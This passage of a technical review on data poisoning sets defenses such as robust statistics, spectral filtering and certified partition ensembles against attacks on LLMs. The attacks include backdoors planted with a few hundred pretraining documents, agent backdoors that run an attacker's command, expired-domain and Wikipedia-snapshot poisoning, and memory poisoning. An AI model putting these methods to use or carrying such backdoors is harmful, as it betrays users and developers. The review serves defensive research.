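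Earlier work had also found that bagging handles outliers better if it draws the most unusual points less often. If it draws five poisoned points at a tenth of the usual rate, about 61% of the resamples contain none of them, and the classifiers trained on those resamples win the vote. But the defender has to know which points are unusual, and attackers can place poisoned points close together so that they look normal.

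The defense also does little to protect a detector like Anagram, which a single copy of an exploit can poison. An attacker who gets three copies into the training data will have at least one in 95% of the resamples.

Much smaller resamples solve part of the problem. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) drew only 100 of the 60,000 MNIST training images for each classifier. The table compares this with ordinary bagging.

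| Poisoned images | Full-size resamples with no poison | Resamples of 100 with no poison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99.2% |
| 100 | Practically 0% | 84.6% |
| 400 | Practically 0% | 51.2% |

This gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the poison looks like. If an attacker changes *r* of *n* images, a resample of *k* images contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)^*k*. In the worst case, every classifier with a changed image switches from the winning digit to the runner-up, and each switch narrows the gap by two votes. The verdict is therefore safe as long as

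1 − (1 − *r*/*n*)^*k* < gap / 2

where the gap is the difference between the two digits' shares of the vote. If 90% of the classifiers choose one digit and 10% another, the gap is 0.8 and the attacker can change 305 images without affecting the result. Jia and colleagues proved that no better guarantee is possible without knowing more about the classifiers.

With 1,000 classifiers, 91.1% of the test images had a correct label that 100 poisoned images, less than 0.2% of the training data, provably couldn't change. The proof refers to all possible resamples, and 1,000 classifiers use only a sample of them, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, not with certainty. To withstand more poison, a defender has to use even smaller resamples, which give each classifier less to learn from.

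### What robust estimates cost

Robust estimates need more clean data to be as precise as the mean and standard deviation. For Gaussian data, the median of about 157 values estimates the center as precisely as the mean of 100. The MAD needs about 2.7 times as much data as the standard deviation, so using it on a week of traffic is roughly like using the standard deviation on two and a half days of traffic.

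The larger problem is the number of features. The obvious way to find a robust center is to take the median of each feature separately, but poisoning can move this center farther as features are added. If 5% of the points are poisoned and all lie far away on the same side in every feature, each median moves by about 0.066 standard deviations. The center as a whole moves by 0.066 times the square root of the number of features, which is about half a standard deviation for Abilene's 54 links and 6.6 standard deviations for 10,000 features.

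The Tukey median avoids this by looking for a point that is central from every direction, not just along each feature. Each point is scored by the smallest share of the data that any flat cut through it leaves on one side, and the Tukey median is the point with the highest score. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that finding it exactly is computationally hard in high dimensions. For decades, statisticians had to choose between estimators that were robust in high dimensions and ones they could compute.

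### Using variance to find the poison

In 2016 two groups of computer scientists independently found practical ways around this problem. Their methods use the fact that a small group of points can move the average far only if the points lie far from the rest of the data, which also increases the variance. Suppose clean data has a variance of 1 in every direction, and poison making up 5% of the points moves the average by half a standard deviation. The poison must then lie about ten standard deviations from the clean average, which adds about 4.75 to the variance in that direction.

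A filter based on this works as follows:

1. Calculate the average and find the direction with the greatest variance.
2. If the variance there is about as large as it should be, accept the average.
3. Otherwise, remove or downweight the points that are most extreme in that direction, and repeat.

The filter uses the same calculation as PCA, but it treats unexpectedly high variance as a sign of poison, whereas the PCA detector treated the direction of greatest variance as normal. Some poison may remain, but it can't move the average much without raising the variance enough to be detected. *From Approximation to Emergence* mentions error bounds for Gaussian data proportional to *ε* · log^(3/2)(1/*ε*), where *ε* is the share of bad data. With 5% bad data, the bound is about 0.26 standard deviations, ignoring constant factors, and it doesn't grow with the number of features.

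The filter requires an estimate of the expected variance. This is available for Gaussian data with a known spread, but the operator of a backbone network has no such standard, and extra variance there could have many benign causes.

Researchers later applied the approach to deep learning. In 2018, Tran and colleagues published Spectral Signatures, a defense against backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. It trains a network on the suspect data, takes the network's internal representation of every example in a class, and finds the direction in which those representations vary most. It then removes the examples most extreme in that direction and retrains. SPECTRE, from 2021, added robust statistics to improve detection.

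This kind of filter is still in use, though recent work has found limits. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, it works best when the network has already grouped the clean examples closely together and the poisoned ones deviate from them in a similar way. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* that commonly used settings were often poor for models that work with program code. They proposed a measure that predicts, without retraining the model, how well a setting will work.

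*GradSentry* (2026) points out that such filters compare examples with one another, so they need plenty of data and work poorly when poisoned examples are far rarer than clean ones. Its own filter for language models scores each example separately, by the pattern of changes it would cause in the model's output layer, but still sets the threshold from the scores of the whole dataset.

### Ensembles with a guarantee

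*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into non-overlapping parts, using a fixed function of each sample's content to assign it to a part. It trains a separate classifier on each part, and the classifiers vote on the prediction. Adding or removing one training sample affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 100 classifiers vote on a flow, and 70 classify it as an attack and 30 as harmless. An attacker must change 20 votes to produce a tie, which takes at least 20 poisoned samples in 20 different parts of the training data. If ties count as attacks, he needs 21. These minimums hold regardless of the learning algorithm or how cleverly he designs the samples. Cretu and colleagues' micro-models also voted, but that defense depended on the attack being brief, whereas this one depends on the number of poisoned samples.

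On MNIST, at least half of the test images were safe against more than 500 added images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small color photographs, at least half were safe against nine, which is less than 0.02% of the training data. The guarantee is weaker there because a classifier for photographs needs many examples, which limits how many parts the training data can be split into. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthened the guarantee by splitting the data more finely and letting each piece contribute to several classifiers.

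Defenses of this kind may not have much room to improve. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs *n* clean samples to be accurate, a training set of *N* samples can withstand only on the order of *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If a detector needs 1,000 flows, a training set of 100,000 would withstand roughly 100 poisoned flows. Dividing the data into parts of 1,000 already comes within a constant factor of that limit. If the conjecture is right, the best way to withstand more poisoned samples is to find a learner that needs less data.

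These numbers are small for an open network. An attacker could easily send a few hundred web requests a day, and could change every vote with as many decoys as Polygraph faced.

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, called partition ensembles the state of the art among defenses with guarantees against general poisoning. They also showed that the usual way of calculating the guarantee can be too pessimistic, because it assumes one bad sample is enough to change a classifier's vote. Suppose ten classifiers vote seven to three and ties go to the current winner, so the attacker has to change three votes. The usual guarantee covers two flipped labels. If analysis shows that each classifier withstands 39 flips, the guarantee rises to 119.

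On CIFAR-10, ten parts analyzed in this way withstood up to 26.5% more label flips, at the median, than 1,000 parts under the usual calculation. The result applies only to flipped labels, and the main tests used infinitely wide neural networks. These networks are equivalent to SVMs and similar methods with a particular kernel, which makes the exact calculation possible.

Partition ensembles can also help against poisoning that their guarantee doesn't cover. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) poisoned 10% of the data used to teach a small language model which answers people prefer, with the aim of making the model mention a chosen subject. Depending on the subject and the randomness of the output, the attack succeeded in 9% to 47% of cases against a single model, but in at most 3% against an ensemble of 20. The poison was so common that it probably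 reached all 20 models, so the vote count alone can't explain the improvement.

Network data raises another difficulty because flows between the same machines are related. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extended the method to related samples, such as graphs of connected items. The samples don't have to be independent, as long as changing one can't move another to a different part.

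### Rare but honest data

All of these defenses limit the influence of any small group of samples, including legitimate ones. If 20 added samples provably can't change an ensemble's verdict on a flow, 20 legitimate samples can't correct a mistaken verdict. Suppose a new program produces 20 harmless flows during the training period, and the ensemble has 1,000 classifiers, each trained on a separate part of the data. At most 20 classifiers will have trained on one of these flows, and the other 980 may vote to block the program's traffic.

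ANTIDOTE also has difficulty with brief, regular events. A backup that fills a link for one hour every night accounts for about 4% of the measurements. Ordinary PCA might learn it as part of normal traffic, but it barely changes the MAD, so the robust detector may raise an alarm every night. An operator could configure the detector to ignore that hour, but an attacker who learned the schedule could then send a flood during the backup.

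## What later work on poisoning deep networks and language models took over

Partition ensembles and Spectral Signatures defend deep networks against poisoning with ideas older than deep learning. It is harder to tell whether researchers who later developed attacks built on the work of the 2000s or reached the same ideas independently. Showing that they built on it requires evidence beyond a resemblance, such as citations, shared authors or reused methods.

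### Who built on whom

The best-documented link between these early attacks and later work on neural networks is research on poisoning support vector machines (SVMs). Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, listed the attacks on worm signatures, spam filters and traffic detectors from 2006 to 2010 and wrote that they "paved the way" for computing poisoned data by optimization. Biggio co-wrote the 2012 attack on SVMs, and he and Roli helped develop the back-gradient method that extended such attacks to neural networks.

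*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) surveys more than 100 papers and also dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, naming Perdisci, Barreno and Newsome. Biggio and Roli co-wrote this survey too, so both histories come from people with a stake in the older work. But other papers give similar credit. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) uses Perdisci's attack on Polygraph to explain how someone can poison data before a system processes it. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) cites the micro-model defense, the SVM attack and both 2006 attacks on Polygraph as earlier work.

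There is less evidence that backdoor attacks descend from the earlier work on detectors. Cinà and colleagues date them to 2017 and give them a separate starting point from the optimization attacks. Dawn Song co-wrote *Polygraph* and *Paragraph*, as well as a 2017 paper by Chen and colleagues on planting backdoors in deep networks. She therefore knew the older attacks well, though this doesn't show that the method came from them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues cite the 2017 paper when they define a backdoor, and they mention no earlier work on poisoning in the main text.

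### Correct labels and harmful content

Clean-label attacks on image classifiers, like red herring attacks on worm signatures, use correctly labeled data. In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues published one in which the attacker slightly alters a picture, for example of a frog, so that the network's internal representation of it is close to that of a particular picture of an airplane. Anyone checking the data still sees a frog labeled as a frog. After training on the altered picture, the network is likely to classify the airplane as a frog. In 2019, Turner and colleagues published backdoor attacks that also use correct labels.

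Deep learning research took the term "delusive" from *Paragraph*, but the methods differ. A red herring takes effect when the worm's author later leaves it out, whereas a backdoor trigger takes effect when the attacker adds it to an input he wants the model to misclassify. Both attacks work because the learner comes to rely on a feature that the attacker can add or remove.

### Systems that keep learning from strangers

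The designers of IDES had worried about insiders who slowly retrain a detector. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations with them, much faster. Microsoft released Tay in 2016 and shut it down after 16 hours because it had begun to post racist comments. Biggio and Roli cite Tay as evidence that poisoning is a practical threat. They also mention an accusation, which Kaspersky Lab denied, that the antivirus company had submitted harmless files to a shared malware database so that competing products would flag them, which resembles an allergy attack.

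Language-model filters that retrain on newly reported attacks are a modern counterpart to signature generators. *Rapid Poison* (2026) shows how an attacker could poison such a filter by submitting the examples it learns from.

### Testing a defense against someone who knows it

Biggio and Roli illustrate the need for such tests with a case of evasion. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the malicious files past it. They suspected that the detector's curved boundary made it robust, but their attack wasn't designed for such a boundary. An attack that followed the classifier's gradient later defeated detectors of this kind.

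Defenses against poisoning have had similar trouble. Koh and colleagues' attacks got past outlier filters, and Shokri and colleagues got past Spectral Signatures by making the trigger less visible in the network's internal representations. Cinà and colleagues found few such tests, however, listing more than 70 defenses but only four attacks designed to get around them. Three of those attacks targeted backdoor defenses, and they mostly broke the same ones.

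### From general error to backdoors

Attacks on SVMs usually aimed to make a classifier wrong as often as possible. Backdoors have since drawn much of the attention. Biggio and Roli give the example of a classifier that recognizes ordinary stop signs but mistakes one bearing the attacker's trigger for a speed-limit sign. Such a model can pass every accuracy test that doesn't include the trigger. A backdoor may also require less poisoned data, since raising a deep network's overall error had proved difficult.

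Some early poisoning attacks already had narrow goals. The focused attack on SpamBayes in 2008 was meant to block a single email, and Kloft and Laskov's attacker wanted a detector to accept one exploit. The shift toward narrower goals was therefore less abrupt than the timeline in Cinà and colleagues' survey suggests, which dates targeted poisoning, aimed at particular inputs, to 2017.

### Poisoning data collected from the web

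An attacker in the 2000s could send traffic directly to the network he wanted to poison. To poison a large modern model, he has to get his data into a collection that other people assemble from the web. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined how to do this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023).

Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after someone compiled the list. If a domain has expired by then, anyone can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning.

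Researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which ones were for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, they bought six expired domains from each and recorded the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

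They then trained a model on a copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 images, or 0.00025%, replaced. An attacker can't change the captions, so they chose images whose captions already suited the attack. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second test, they made a safety filter treat a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already bought domains for this purpose and found none.

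Poisoning Wikipedia requires a different method because editors usually undo vandalism quickly. Many training sets use official snapshots of the site, which record the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could estimate when a snapshot would reach an article, typically to within about half an hour. An attacker could edit the article just before then, and the snapshot would keep the change even if an editor removed it minutes later. The researchers estimated that such edits could get into 6.5% of English Wikipedia, though editing limits and bans would probably keep an attacker well below that.

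"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposed two defenses. A dataset's publisher can add a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that reveals any change. Six of the ten datasets studied now include these hashes. But harmless changes, such as resizing, also alter the hash. Of 2.9 million images from one dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals. For Wikipedia, the paper suggested taking snapshots in random order, or holding each one back while trusted editors correct it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50% to 90%. Designers of signature generators had earlier proposed using old traffic and random collection periods for much the same reason.

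Neither defense helps much if the attacker slowly makes small changes that look valid to human editors. The rest of the web has no trusted snapshot or editors. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identified public comment sections as another place where attackers can insert text, since anyone can post there without owning the page. It also introduced a method for estimating how much of this text survives developers' filtering before training.

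### The experiment with 250 documents

Earlier studies of language models usually gave the attacker a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption the attacker would have to write more poisoned text as models grew. Souly and colleagues tested whether this was true.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and ran every setup three times, for 72 models in all.

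Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and produce gibberish afterward. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and considered the attack successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

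With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200 at every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1% of the training tokens, an attacker would have needed about 7,000 such documents for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest.

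Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples it was trained on. They also fine-tuned two chat models (trained them further on a smaller dataset) to answer harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

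*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that gibberish is a much simpler goal than stealing data, and that the largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues was far smaller than leading commercial ones. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors planted this early survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

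### Why a fixed count changes the meaning of the older bounds

Kearns and Li's limit explains why more clean data doesn't necessarily help against a backdoor. Their attacker has to match the honest examples of some unusual type of input, but a backdoor's trigger may never occur in honest text. If it doesn't, the attacker has no honest examples to match, and adding clean documents provides no evidence about what should follow the trigger. The attacker still needs enough poisoned documents for the model to learn the pattern, but that requirement is a number of documents rather than a share of the training data.

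The older bounds remain correct, but they concern average error, and a trigger that ordinary users never type adds almost nothing to that average. A defender who takes "0.00016% poisoned" to mean "at most about 0.00016% wrong" would be right about ordinary text but would still have a compromised model.

Limits like Kloft and Laskov's depend on the attacker's share of the traffic, so a busy site is safer than a quiet one. More clean training data does not protect a language model from backdoors in the same way. Anagram, an older detector, had a similar weakness, since a single copy of an exploit could poison it however much other traffic it had seen.

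Guarantees stated as a number of samples are easier to apply, but hard to achieve. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a partition ensemble needs more than 500 models, even if they all agree. Splitting the 260 billion tokens among 501 models would give each about 520 million, enough for a model of only 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter.

Shares still matter to an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares of corrupted text and measured how much their perplexity on clean text rose. The increase followed a power law:

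increase ≈ *C* · *ε*^*a*

where *ε* is the poisoned share. They proved that under standard smoothness assumptions *a* should generally be 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the harm. The measured exponent wasn't a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. Their explanation draws on robust statistics, and they cite the 2012 SVM attack as earlier work, so this line of research does have documented roots in the older period.

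### How the number varies

Later experiments support the idea that the count matters, but the required number varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent send hidden commands to its software tools. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) made chat models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make an agent download and run an attacker's program.

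| Study | Training stage | Poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | 250 documents | Gibberish after the trigger at every model size |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 examples | Backdoor commonly installed; never below 750 |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Fine-tuning | 90 examples | Over 90% success |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | About 500,000 documents | Malicious command for 20% of prompts |
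| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | 2,500 documents | Malicious command for 1.4% of prompts |

The results aren't directly comparable. *SilentCall* counted a backdoor as installed only if it worked at least 90% of the time, while Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as successful if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

*SilentCall* provides the most direct test of whether a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data. In 161 fine-tuning runs on one model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success showed no steady trend across runs grouped by share. Hu and colleagues always used the same amount of training text, so their results can't separate the effect of number from that of share.

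Their experiment does fill a gap that Souly and colleagues left. In it, they trained models from scratch on poisoned text and then turned them into agents using only clean data. The figures in the table are for a trigger made of rare characters, which an attacker has to put where the agent will read it. A more dangerous trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, because a user at that company could set it off without the attacker doing anything more. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, a 4-billion-parameter model produced the malicious command for 92.0% of such prompts after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last.

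Larger models were easier to poison. With the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar pattern in fine-tuning. Five poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 96% on a model with 7 billion parameters and 25% on one with 1.5 billion, although the 25% figure comes from a single run.

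### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that the amount of clean data can matter after all, and that more of it can help the attacker. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 similar lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered 72% of test prompts from Michael in German and none from anyone else.

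They suggest that the copy might at first associate the German tendency with the number task instead of the name, because every poisoned example contains both. The clean lists rule this out because they contain the task without the German tendency, which leaves the name as the explanation. Additional training on the poisoned lists alone did not have the same effect.

An image classifier behaved similarly. The researchers added a white patch to 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labeled them all as 7. The patch then made the classifier mistake other digits for a 7 in 9.8% of cases. After they added 9,000 correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%.

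The effect requires clean data of the same kind as the poison, and unrelated instruction data weakened it. It also requires a minimum number of poisoned examples, which adding clean data can't replace. A defender who trains a model on a suspicious batch alone and sees no harm therefore has little evidence that the batch is safe. RONI might fail for this reason, because it tests each message with only 20 others.

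### Feedback and memory

Developers also train chat models on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and an attacker can poison this data too. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, the attacker first poisons 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, then poisons the preference data by swapping the preferred and rejected answers whenever the trigger appears.

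Some systems look up documents or stored memories each time they answer. In 2024, Chen, Song and colleagues published AgentPoison, an attack on an agent's memory. Song was also one of the researchers who attacked Polygraph. AgentPoison stretches the usual meaning of poisoning because the model itself doesn't change, but the attacker still corrupts data that the system relies on.

*Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) measured how often poisoned documents led a model to give the attacker's chosen answer to 100 questions. The model gave that answer 17 times with no poisoned documents, 60 times with one, and 96 times with five. A defense called TrustRAG reduced the count with five documents from 96 to 32, but the count with one stayed at 60 and the count with none rose from 17 to 29. Anyone who tested TrustRAG only against five poisoned documents would have overestimated its protection.

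### Old defenses at the new scale

Removing suspicious training data is still a common defense, but backdoors have changed how defenders identify it. Several older filters removed points that a model fitted badly. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) notes that neural networks usually learn backdoor samples more easily than clean ones, so such a filter would tend to keep the poison. Its method deliberately trains a model with a strong backdoor, uses that model to recognize the poisoned samples, and trains a new model on the rest.

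Filters still remove rare but clean data. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for images with captions, removed 5% to 10% of each of three datasets that contained no poison. When the researchers mixed the three in equal parts, it removed 20% of the mixture, including 41% of the images from one source and 6% of those from another.

Filtering is harder still when an attack needs only a small number of documents. If 250 are enough and a filter catches 99% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant 25,000 for 250 to get through. Planting that many is difficult, but it is less than a fifth of the 155,000 the attacker would have needed at a share of 0.1%. Poisoned documents may also look ordinary. Hu and colleagues' most effective ones stated in prose, for example in a note about a software change, that a certain path calls for a certain command. With the file-path trigger, documents like these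 succeeded for 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for sample conversations showing the behavior.

Some defenders inspect the trained model instead of its training data. The US standards agency NIST has run a competition on detecting poisoned models and published a large collection of models labeled as poisoned or clean. But Cinà and colleagues found that only about one in six defenses had been tested against more than one kind of trigger.

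Hu and colleagues concluded that developers can't guarantee clean training data and should also check what an agent does. They recommended running agents in restricted environments, allowing only approved commands, and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These limits, like the fixed rules planned for IDES in 1988, don't depend on what the system has learned.
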